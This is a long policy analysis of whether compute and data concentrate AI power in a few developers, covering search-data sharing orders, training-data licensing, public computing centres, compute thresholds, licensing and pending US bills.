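Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2 on the Capabilities Index, about six points above Z.ai's GLM-5.1, which scored 149.9. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, so the supply of chips probably limits how many agents a company can run.

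Small differences in model quality can make the gap in completed work even larger. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of its attempts, while one that is right 98% of the time finishes 13%. The weaker model needs 2.8 times as many attempts for each success. If its owner also has a tenth as many chips, and each attempt takes the same compute, it completes about 1/28 as much work. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, which makes the difference smaller.

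How much work a company can do depends on its models as well as its number of chips, because a model that needs less compute per task can partly make up for having fewer chips. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored within 4 points of Claude Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis's index at about an eighth of the cost per task. Prices include profit margins, so the difference in compute per task may not be eightfold, but it is probably large. No public source reports how many agents each company could run, so estimates have to rely on each company's compute and guesses about how much each task needs.

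When a model's weights are open, the company that trained it doesn't have to supply the chips to run it. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice the volume OpenAI had handled for outside developers at the end of March. Open-model developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai can therefore have far more influence than their own chips would allow.

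Open weights let more companies offer a good model, but they don't increase the supply of computing power, and somebody still has to own the chips that run the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen. At one byte per parameter, holding one copy would take nearly 40 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Those chips could serve many users at once, but serving millions would take many more.

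### What each side means by concentration

The disagreement goes back at least to May 2023, when a leaked memo by a senior Google engineer claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had significant protection from competitors. Vipra and Korinek disputed this for the most advanced models. Both claims were mainly about who could build a good model. The memo has proved fairly accurate on that question, since several companies with much less compute than the leaders are only months behind them.

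*The End of the Foundation Model Era* also relies on quality when it argues that open models push prices down. A three-month gap may be small enough for that in ordinary office work. Quality also matters for misuse, because an attacker may need only a few copies of a model. The capability for this kind of harm is already widespread. Epoch AI found that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

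Marty and Warin are concerned with who can train the next model. A country that can only download models depends on other countries' companies continuing to publish them, and those companies can change their minds. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2024 that open AI was the way forward. By early 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing to keep its next model closed, and it then said it would eventually offer open versions. If developers stopped publishing strong models, the gap between open and closed models would grow even if the distribution of chips stayed the same.

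Dylan Patel's forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic will soon have most of the world's compute is about total work. It could be right even if every other developer had an equally good model, because the two companies could still run more agents than everyone else combined. The fifth link is therefore well supported for total work but much weaker for quality, because the companies with the most compute are usually ahead, but only by months. If AI does more of the research, that lead could lengthen even while shares of compute stay level. Epoch AI's estimate of the lead has risen from three months to four, which is too small a change to show that this has begun.

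## Rules that act on data

Rules on data can act on the first link, by changing how much training material developers have, or on the third, by changing who benefits from the records users leave behind. In the largest attempts so far, which concern the third link, authorities in Europe and the United States have ordered Google to share search data with its competitors.

### The European order

The Digital Markets Act, an EU law on very large online platforms, has required Google since March 2024 to give rival search engines access to anonymised search data. Google offered a dataset that almost nobody bought. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the past 13 months. The data was also four and a half months old, on average, when buyers received it. The 30-user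 threshold removed between 90 and 100% of unique queries, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Small search engines most need help with rare queries, as the Cliqz experiment showed, so the dataset left out most of what a newcomer would have wanted.

On 16 July 2026 the Commission issued a binding order specifying what Google must share. The order covers the words people type, the results they see, the position of each result, what they click, their language and their device type. It excludes account details, search histories, exact times and the web addresses of adverts. Google must delete very long queries and those with rare terms, such as full names or passwords. Each remaining user must belong to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language.

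Wolters Kluwer's legal commentary *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* notes that under these rules, a query of common words can stay in the data even if only one person has ever typed it. This should make the new dataset far more useful for rare searches than the old one, but it leaves some privacy risk.

Search engines and AI chatbots that search the web can apply. An applicant must have offered search in the EU for at least two years, or be less than two years old and have raised over €50 million. It must also have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and pass an independent audit every year. Wolters Kluwer objects that the capital requirement shuts out good start-ups with little money. Read literally, the conditions also exclude a company that was founded three years ago and launched its search service last year, however much it has raised.

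The price covers Google's cost of preparing and sending the data, plus a limited return on the capital it uses to do so. Google can add a margin in exceptional cases, for example when the buyer is a very large search company. Buyers split the recurring common costs equally, so a small search engine will pay the same share as OpenAI would. Each buyer can receive data for up to five years, and Google sends the data at least seven days after people make their searches. Google has to start sharing in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

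Google says the order endangers privacy. ABC News' *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026) reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said private searches would reach "unfamiliar companies, without adequate anonymization of the data". When AOL published search logs without names in 2006, journalists still identified some users by reading their searches in sequence. The Commission's order reduces that danger by linking at most three queries from the same person. Buyers must also keep the data separate from their other records so that they can't match the two. These protections are much stronger than AOL's, but they depend partly on buyers honoring their contracts.

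Google appealed against the EU's order to share data and open Android in September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data, open Android*. It also asked the EU's General Court to suspend the order during the appeal, as The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports. No ruling on that request seems to have been published.

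### The American remedy

The American order followed a court's finding that Google had broken competition law by paying browser and phone companies to make it their exclusive default search engine. These deals gave Google data that its rivals couldn't get. In a week's sample of 3.7 million different search phrases, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta (2025) ordered Google in *United States v. Google LLC* to share part of its search index and some data on users' clicks with "qualified competitors" at marginal cost.

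Each competitor gets a single snapshot of the index, Google's database of web pages. The snapshot lists each page's address and spam score, and when Google first saw and last visited the page. The competitor still has to collect the pages itself. Mehta refused to make Google hand over its data on advertising, its database of facts about people and places, or the data it uses to train its Gemini models. The judgment lasts six years.

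Neither authority wants search data used to train general-purpose AI models, and the Commission explicitly forbids buyers to do so. That restriction may matter little to them, because Google, which has more search data than anyone else and plenty of chips, considered using click data in the main training phase of Gemini and decided that the benefit didn't justify it. The orders may help a chatbot find better web pages to base its answers on, but they barely affect the first link, between more data and demand for AI hardware.

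The American remedy has moved slowly. Google has appealed, arguing in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* that sharing would threaten privacy and discourage competitors from building their own products. The Justice Department and several states have appealed too (Bloomberg Law, *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026). In May 2026 Mehta declined to pause the data-sharing order because sharing was still months away (MLex, *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026), but Google can ask again. Both sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). They also disagree about what the order requires (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

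Even if both orders survive, they probably won't change Google's market share much. Allcott and colleagues estimated that giving Bing all of Google's click data would not change that share, because habit and inattention keep people with Google. Mehta let Google keep paying to be the default search engine, though he banned exclusive deals. Small search engines have more to gain from the data, and Mehta expected them to benefit most.

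### The incentive to gather data

Compulsory sharing can help an entrant and still reduce the amount of data that companies collect. Hagiu and Wright studied sharing rules with their model of companies that learn from customers. Under the model's formula, the slow-learning entrant in the earlier example needed an advantage of 4.1 in other respects to beat an incumbent that had learned all it could. If a rule gave the entrant half of the incumbent's learning at the start, it would need an advantage of only 1.3.

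A rule that also covers future data changes how companies compete today. Suppose two new companies have equally good products, and whichever serves the market this year will learn enough to make its product worth $10 more to each customer next year. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, each company will sell at a loss of up to $9 per customer to win the market. If the winner has to share everything it learns for free, both companies will have the better product next year, so neither can charge extra for it and neither will sell at a loss this year. Customers then pay $9 more now and gain $10 next year, which is worth $9 today, so overall they are as well off as they would be without the rule.

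They do lose if the data is expensive to collect. If recording and checking it costs $4 per customer, a company that can keep the data will spend the $4 to gain $9. A company that has to give the data away won't collect it, and the product won't improve.

Search clicks are close to the first case, because Google records them while running a service that already pays for itself. The Commission's price formula also allows an extra margin if Google can show that its own use of the data doesn't cover the cost of collecting it. A similar rule for chatbots would be more dangerous. A developer would have little reason to pay contractors to write and rank answers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, if its competitors could buy the results for the cost of sending them.

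Expert witnesses in the American case disagreed about how large this effect would be. Kevin Murphy, for Google, said the company would innovate less if it had to share the results for up to ten years. Dr Chipty, for the government, expected stronger competitors to make Google innovate more. Mehta mostly agreed with Chipty, partly because search advertising brings in most of Google's money. But he also shortened the list of data and limited the index to a single snapshot to reduce any harm.

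Sharing can also weaken recipients' incentive to develop their own technology. The Chinese search company in Lei and colleagues' experiment learned more slowly while it relied on suggestions from the market leader. The Commission wants its seven-day delay and five-year limit to push buyers to develop their own technology.

Wolters Kluwer argues that Google has a strong incentive to deliver its search data late or in poor condition, because the price will earn it almost nothing and the buyers are its competitors. By contrast, a patent owner who has to license a patent usually wants many customers and is tempted to charge too much. The order requires no independent audit of Google's costs and gives buyers no temporary access while the price is being settled.

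### Who gains from shared data, and whether they buy more chips

If data and compute are complements, shared data should help the companies with the most chips more than it helps others, and might make them want even more chips. We can use the Chinchilla law to test this for ordinary training text. Suppose three developers each have 10 trillion tokens, and a new rule gives each another 10 trillion of the same quality.

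| Compute for the training run | Loss before | Loss after | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.895 | 1.895 | none |
| 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.872 | 1.869 | 0.003 |
| 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.862 | 1.856 | 0.006 |

The smallest developer gains nothing, because it can't afford to train on the extra text. The largest gains about twice as much as the middle one. The two larger developers also have a reason to buy more compute, up to 20% more if each drop in loss is worth the same amount of money. While chips are scarce, these developers would mostly take chips from other buyers and push up the price. The smallest developer could then be worse off, because it can't use the extra text and would pay more for chips.

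The effect on the whole chip market would still be small. Final training runs at the five leading developers used an estimated 3 to 7% of the world's AI compute, so 20% more compute for those runs would add about 1% to total demand. If the compute for all their research and development rose by 20%, total demand would rise by about 6%. That is an upper estimate, because it assumes a rule that doubles every developer's supply of good text, which nobody is proposing.

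The claim fails when companies differ more in data than in compute. The table assumes that all three start with the same amount of text. A company as short of clicks as Cliqz could gain more from shared data than a much richer competitor that already has plenty of it.

It also fails when a developer has been using compute to make up for missing data. With a larger dataset, the developer can stop using methods that need as much compute as *q0* and rent fewer chips. So sharing is most likely to cut demand for chips in small, specialised fields where developers use extra compute because they have little data. It is most likely to raise demand among large developers that have run out of good text and have no cheap way to replace it.

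For search data, the extra demand for hardware would come mainly from chatbot use. If better search results attract more people to chatbots, running them will take more chips, and writing an answer probably takes more computation than listing links. Each company that receives the data will also process its own copy and build its own index. The added computation could raise total demand a little even if no company trains a larger language model.

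### Public collections and data trusts

Governments, universities and charities can also make more data available for anyone to use. Unlike compulsory sharing, this takes nothing from companies that have paid to collect data, so it does less to discourage them from collecting more. It acts on the first link and gives every developer more data to train on.

Srnicek's objection was that the largest companies would benefit most, since they have the computers to use the data others give away. AlphaFold 2 partly supports him. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, an open archive of protein structures built by scientists over decades, so a company with a lot of compute was the first to benefit greatly from public data. But the archive was also open to the academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, which the team could not have done if DeepMind had owned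 the archive. Open data may therefore make it much easier for others to catch up, even if it does little to stop a rich company from getting ahead.

Public datasets help smaller developers most where a useful model is cheap to train. A public collection of court records or medical images could help universities and small companies, since few of them would need a frontier developer's budget to use it. A vast general collection would mostly help developers that are short of text, and those developers have the most chips. The Chinese government's planned national datasets fall between these two cases. Chinese text is scarce online, but Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI compute, so many Chinese developers may run short of chips before they run short of data. Public computing facilities could make open data more useful to them.

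A data trust offers more control than an open archive. It is a legal body that manages data for the people who supplied it, deciding who can use it and on what terms. For example, patients could let a trust manage their medical records. The trustees might give the records to universities for free, charge large companies, and require anyone who trains a model on them to let local hospitals run it. This would answer part of Srnicek's objection, because the largest users would have to give something back.

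The Commission's price formula does something similar on a small scale, because it lets Google charge an extra margin to very large buyers but never to small and medium-sized ones. A trust could go further, but it has bargaining power only over data that developers can't get elsewhere, so it has little over web pages they copied years ago. Its own rules can also favor large companies. If every project needs a lawyer and a long security review, a large company will manage more easily than a university department.

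### Paying for training data

A rule that makes developers pay for the work they train on would protect the people who produce it and could keep new work coming. It would also raise the cost of entering the market, and the burden could be heavier for developers with smaller budgets. News Corp's deal with OpenAI is worth about $50 million a year, and Reddit's with Google is worth $60 million. Their combined $110 million equals 1.6% of what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025, but 78% of the $141 million that the Chinese developer MiniMax spent in a year on compute for research and development.

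MiniMax might have negotiated a lower price, but a flat fee, like the cost of a training run, is lowest per customer for the largest company. HarperCollins's price of $5,000 a book has the same effect because it doesn't depend on how much the buyer earns from the book. A royalty on revenue would avoid this. At 1%, Anthropic would have owed $45 million on its 2025 revenue, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would owe $100,000.

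A payment rule would also favour companies that trained on free text before the rule took effect. They would have to pay for text in future training runs, but they could use their existing models to write some of the new training material. A newcomer would have to buy more text or train on the output of another company's model. The rule could reduce this advantage by requiring payment for past use too, but courts and developers would then have to establish what each model was trained on.

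Rules on data could raise or lower chip purchases. If licences are expensive, a developer may generate its own training examples, which takes more compute. In subjects such as history or law, where answers are hard to check, it would more often have to train on less text, which would make a larger training run less worthwhile.

Exclusive licences threaten competition more directly than high prices do, because they give one company control of data that everyone could otherwise use. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that most licences are not exclusive, so this isn't yet a widespread problem. Banning the largest developers from signing exclusive deals would keep it that way at little cost, though some owners would earn less because buyers often pay more for data their competitors can't have.

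### Limits on reusing customers' data

Privacy rules also act on the third link, by limiting what a company can learn from its own users. EU data protection law generally stops a company from collecting personal data for one purpose and then using it for an incompatible one. Developers have also set some limits themselves, such as leaving business customers' data out of training by default.

Limits on data slow the data feedback loop, but they don't necessarily help smaller companies catch up. If a privacy rule halved the data of two large search engines with a learning curve like Bing's, both would get worse by the same amount, so the gap between them would not change. A company as small as Cliqz would probably lose more on rare queries, because it would start with less data.

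Consent rules can also favour companies that people already know. A person who uses one chatbot every day may agree to share their chats with it but refuse a new company they have never heard of. A company with many products can ask its own users for consent, while a start-up that buys data has to rely on consent that someone else obtained.

A rule that stops a developer from training on people's chats prevents it from using one person's chats to improve the chatbot for others, but the chatbot may still remember what each person has told it. A leader would then find it harder to win its competitors' customers and just as easy to keep its own. Letting people take their chat history and saved preferences with them when they switch would reduce the leader's advantage in keeping customers. It would also discourage data collection less than compulsory sharing does, because a competitor would get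 a person's data only after persuading that person to switch.

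## Rules that act on compute

Governments can regulate compute more easily than data because chips are physical objects that few companies make. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by nineteen researchers, several of them at OpenAI, compares the inputs to AI on four properties: whether outsiders can detect an input, whether someone can keep it from a particular user, how easily people can measure it, and how few suppliers it has. Compute rates high on all four, while data rates low on detection and concentration of suppliers and medium on the other two.

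The European Commission's example of 36 trillion tokens would take up about 144 terabytes, which fits on half a dozen large hard drives. Training a frontier model on that text takes tens of thousands of chips and a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips.

Even so, governments don't always know where the chips are. Smugglers have taken large numbers into China, and in December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted there through the company Megaspeed. He said he had been unaware of it. A developer can also rent chips in another country without moving them.

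Rules on compute act mainly on the fourth and fifth links in the argument. Some give more people access to chips, and others impose supervision or limits on the companies that use the most.

### Public computing centres and subsidies

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of shared control over AI, finds that the ideal of a common resource is furthest from reality for compute. One of its examples is EuroHPC, which pools publicly owned supercomputers across Europe. Since a 2024 change in its rules, EuroHPC has set up "AI Factories", which offer European users time on these machines for AI training.

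EuroHPC's largest machine, JUPITER, opened in Germany in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. OpenAI used about 70 times as much compute at the end of that year. A team with sole use of JUPITER, running it at 40% of its peak speed, could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 12 days but would need about 20 months for a training run as large as Grok 4's. In practice, the team would have to share the machine with climate scientists and physicists.

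Universities can use a facility of this size to train medium-sized models and study other people's, but it can't support a new frontier developer. In 2025 the EU announced plans for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Even if each chip did the work of three H100s, all five sites would equal about 1.5 million H100s, slightly fewer than OpenAI alone used at the end of 2025.

India has relied more on subsidies, paying part of the cost when researchers and start-ups rent chips from private companies. By late 2025 the IndiaAI Mission offered about 38,000 processors for less than a dollar an hour each. That was about 3% of Anthropic's total at the time, and a smaller share in H100-equivalents because some of the processors are weaker than an H100. The programme's total budget is about $1.2 billion over five years, an amount Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every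 11 days in the third quarter of 2026.

As long as factories can't produce more chips, a subsidy mostly changes who gets the existing ones. It also raises the price for everyone who doesn't receive the subsidy, including small companies in countries without such a programme. A government that orders its own chips years ahead has the same effect on other buyers, but it knows how many chips it will get.

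### Access to clouds and review of partnerships

A fair-access duty would make cloud companies serve all AI developers on similar terms, including those that compete with their own AI products. The EU's Data Act goes part of the way. Since September 2025 it has required cloud companies to help customers move to a competitor, and from January 2027, under the act as adopted, they may not charge customers for switching. The act makes it easier to leave Amazon, which owned about twice as many chips at the end of 2025 as Anthropic used, but it gives a start-up no right to any of Amazon's chips.

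A rule that everyone must pay the same price wouldn't help small developers much while chips are scarce, because the leading developers can pay more than almost anyone else. A duty to reserve capacity would help more. If Amazon had to keep 5% of its chips for small developers at ordinary prices, those developers would have about 125,000 H100-equivalents, five times as much as JUPITER and a tenth of what Anthropic used. The regulator would then have to decide which developers count as small and stop them from reselling their share at a profit.

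Competition authorities can also review the partnerships in which cloud companies invest in AI developers and rent them chips. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority spent over a year reviewing Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, which ran mostly on Microsoft's chips. In March 2025 it concluded that it had no merger to investigate, because Microsoft had gained influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained control. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch clouds and for other companies to get chips, but the study didn't require anyone to change a contract.

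These reviews have therefore had little effect on who gets compute. They are also badly suited to newer deals. When xAI rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, about 300,000 H100-equivalents went from one frontier developer to another, equal to a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Because neither company bought the other, a rental like this may never reach a merger authority, although it changes the balance between competitors as much as many takeovers do. Regulators could close this gap by requiring frontier developers to report very large compute contracts before they take effect.

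### Thresholds on training compute

The other group of rules applies to the largest users of compute. Under the EU's AI Act, the authorities presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can change the threshold or apply the same duties to a model below it.

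A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses the same figure. The table compares these thresholds with estimates of actual training compute.

| Model or rule | Training FLOP |
|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 (speculative estimate) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
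| California's threshold | 10²⁶ |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ |

If these estimates are right, Kimi K2.5 is below the EU threshold and GPT-5 is below California's, although the two models scored about the same on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Kimi also has open weights, so nobody can withdraw a version once Moonshot has published it.

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. Developers' training compute grows about fivefold a year, so more of them cross the threshold, including some who are far behind the leaders. Better methods also cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a third each year, so an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP when a law passed would take less than 4 × 10²⁴ three years later. A regulator would have to lower the threshold to keep covering the same dangerous abilities, but raise it to cover only the leading developers. *Computing Power and the Governance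 of AI* argues that compute works better for singling out the leading developers, as long as larger runs keep producing the most capable models.

Proposed international agreements differ even more in their compute thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify limits on training. The strictest would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, another above 10²⁵, and two above 10²⁷. Grok 4 would be illegal under the first two and would need a licence or monitoring under the other two.

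### Reinforcement learning and inference

A law that counts only the steps that adjust a model's parameters would miss most of the compute in reinforcement learning when few attempts succeed. It would miss 97% in the earlier example, where one attempt in a hundred succeeds. The European Commission avoids most of this problem by also counting the generation of training data, but it has to rely on developers' records to know how much generation took place.

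A developer can also start with somebody else's open-weight model and add a small amount of training. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on adapting models for national use, puts the compute for its larger model at 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a twentieth of the EU threshold. Continued training on text and a long round of reinforcement learning account for 85% of the total. If the developer had assumed that its chips always ran at 30% of peak speed, instead of using measured speeds, the total would have been less than half as large. Whether a model crosses a legal threshold can therefore depend on how its developer calculates compute, even if the developer is acting in good faith.

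Inference is a bigger gap, because none of the main thresholds counts the compute used after training, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training*. Ansari suggests that by letting a model reason for longer or make many attempts, a developer might get from 10²⁴ FLOP of training what would otherwise take 10²⁶. That hundredfold reduction is an illustration, and no experiment has shown it for general abilities. Epoch AI's estimate is better supported. It finds that step-by-step reasoning improves a model about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, which is enough to move a model from one side of a threshold to the other.

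A more basic weakness of training thresholds, for the argument about concentration, is that they treat two companies with the same model alike, even if one has ten times as many chips and can do far more work with that model.

Two of the agreements in *How to Catch a GPU* would also limit processing speed. One would ban systems faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, equal to about 10,000 H100s, and the other would set the limit at 10²⁰, or about 100,000. A speed limit can cover inference as well as training, because it doesn't depend on what the chips are doing. But a developer could split its work between several systems just under the limit, so inspectors would have to find out which systems were sharing work.

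Governments could instead regulate inference directly, for example by making cloud companies identify large customers and keep records of their use. Ansari lists 20 such methods and finds that AI companies already use the underlying technology for 15 of them, but an inspector can't necessarily trust a company's own usage records. Ansari judges that none of the methods would work well against a capable government running a model on its own chips. Controls built into a model also stop working if someone retrains it.

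### Reporting and licensing

Reporting is the mildest way to supervise large users, and the other rules depend on it. Cloud companies are well placed to do it. Heim and colleagues explain that these companies already know, without reading a customer's files, how many chips the customer rents, for how long, how the chips connect, and how much data moves in and out. Chips running a model for users constantly exchange data with the internet, while chips training a model mostly read data stored nearby. Reinforcement learning probably makes training harder to distinguish from serving users by the type of computation, because much of reinforcement learning is running the model.

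*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that policies often assume compute controls are technically feasible without showing that they are. A regulator needs some way to check a developer's reported FLOP count. Comparing it with the cloud company's bill would catch large errors, but a company that owns its chips, such as Google, has no cloud bill that outsiders can inspect.

Licensing goes further by requiring developers to get permission first. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who accept oversight should be able to train potentially risky frontier systems. It argues that the burden on the industry would be small, since only a few companies can train such systems, and only once or twice a year.

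The United States has moved towards licensing without passing a law. In summer 2026, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a general release in July. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, believes this made government approval a formal practice. But a voluntary request doesn't give the company a right of appeal or the public a published standard.

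### The bills before Congress

In early December 2026, members of Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

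| Bill | Main sponsors | Main difference | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Approval needed before release | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government safety standards and possible limits on growth | Government staff inside the companies |

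The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered developers that had used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Developers with enough revenue had further duties if they had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and the strictest duties began at $10 billion. OpenAI's research compute alone cost about $13 billion in 2024 and 2025, while MiniMax's cost $141 million in a year.

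Spending is a better measure of a company's size than the FLOP in its largest run, because it includes experiments and reinforcement learning. But these duties applied only to developers that passed 10²⁶ operations. The bill let the regulator raise the thresholds, but the summary mentions no power to lower them, which the regulator would need if smaller runs became dangerous.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills that would let a regulator limit growth. Officials could require a developer to stay within limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on the inputs it uses, which could include compute. The bill would also create emergency powers to stop models that pose an immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues consider it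 the strongest of the bills, but object that most of its measures would begin only after 18 months. At the current growth rate, the largest training runs would use 11 times as much compute by then.

How a law limits compute growth would affect competition. Suppose one developer has 2 million chips and another has 200,000. If the law lets each at most double its compute every year, the larger one stays ten times larger as long as both grow at the limit. If the law instead caps every developer at 2 million chips, a smaller developer that triples its compute every year catches up in just over two years.

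Slower growth would also lengthen the delay between leaders and followers. If compute only doubled each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute would be 15 months behind instead of ten, by the simple calculation used earlier. A percentage limit would therefore protect the companies already ahead, while giving society more time to prepare for each new model.

### Fewer developers or more

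The two groups of rules are in tension because supervision is easier when a few developers have most of the compute, while public computing and fair-access duties aim to spread it.

The case for having few frontier developers rests partly on the risk of irreversible harm. If someone steals or publishes a dangerous model, the authorities can't find every copy, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. They have to act before or during training, when the developer still needs a large, visible data centre. A government with 100 qualified inspectors could send 20 to each of five frontier developers, but only two to each of 50. More developers also mean more chances for one to be careless. If each had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in a year, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 5% with five developers and 39% with 50.

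That calculation exaggerates the danger of spreading a fixed amount of compute. A company with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many agents and experiments, so it probably has more chances to cause an accident. If risk depends mainly on how much AI is running, dividing the same chips among more companies raises it much less than that calculation implies. The point about inspectors is stronger, because they have to learn each company's security, staff and methods.

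The case for more developers is that governments can't reliably supervise companies they depend on. If two companies did most of the world's AI work, as Dylan Patel expects, a government that shut one of them down might stop hospitals, banks and its own offices from working. The companies would know this when they negotiated over safety rules. They would also employ most of the people who understand the technology. A government that controlled those two companies would have enormous power, and its critics would have few other developers to turn to. Heim and colleagues, who generally favour regulating compute, warn that companies could capture their regulators and that officials could abuse their control.

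Developers already take part in writing the rules. OpenAI called for licensing of powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. It was the clear leader then, and a licence would have been one more obstacle for newcomers. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. After safety advocates criticised the draft, Anthropic said it would revise it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. This shows that a large developer tries to influence the law, but not that it succeeds. The three bills before Congress in December were all stronger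 than a company acting only in its own interest would probably ask for.

Supervising a few leading companies achieves more the further ahead they are. The best open-weight models are only months behind, so controls on the leaders mostly delay the spread of dangerous abilities. A few months can be enough to repair software before attackers get a new hacking ability, but permanently preventing a dangerous ability from spreading would require rules for followers too, in China as well as the United States. The leading companies' power may last longer than their technical lead, because it depends on how many chips they have, and followers can't copy chips.

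Governments can partly avoid choosing between wider access and closer supervision by helping more organisations run models while supervising the training of the largest ones. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on public chips depends less on the leading companies, and inspectors have no additional frontier developer to watch. This policy leaves the leaders' share of compute almost unchanged unless the public programme is very large. It also depends on developers continuing to publish good open-weight models, which a strict licensing system might discourage.

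### A model of compute prices and safety

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examined part of this dispute with a mathematical model. Developers compete to build a new technology, and each buys compute at a price that a policy-maker can influence. A developer uses an amount Xₚ to improve its system's performance, p, and an amount Xₛ to make it safe:

p = B × Xₚ^β

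s = A × Xₛ^α / p^θ

A and B measure how productive each kind of spending is, and α and β measure how strongly the results grow with compute. Safety, s, is the odds that the developer causes no disaster, so an s of 9 means a 90% chance of no disaster. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. These letters are unrelated to those in the Chinchilla law.

Each developer's chance of winning equals its share of all developers' total performance. The winner gets a fixed prize if there is no disaster, and all developers suffer a loss if there is one. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, and in another only the winner can. Jensen and colleagues computed the outcomes by adjusting each developer's spending in response to the others' until none had a reason to change. They checked their conclusions for many values of the constants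 but did not prove them in general.

When the developers are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller. Suppose that two developers each have an s of 9, and that each doubles its spending on both performance and safety. This multiplies s by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, s falls to 7.6, and the chance that neither causes a disaster falls from 81% to 78%. If θ is 0.5 instead, s rises to 10.7 and the chance rises to 84%. A compute subsidy for all developers could therefore help or harm, depending on θ, which nobody has measured well. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which training for helpfulness and training for harmlessness improved at similar rates as models grew, but that is very indirect evidence about disasters.

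A small subsidy to a single developer can make everyone less safe by intensifying the competition. A very large one makes a disaster very unlikely, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer can spend freely on safety. When one developer is more productive and θ is moderately high, subsidising that developer improves safety more than giving the same subsidy to a weaker competitor. At still higher θ, the safest choice is to subsidise nobody.

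Subsidising the more careful developer does not always help either, because a competitor may cut its own spending on safety to keep up. Helping the careful developer is reliably better only if the competitor greatly underestimates how hard safety is, and if only the winner can cause a disaster.

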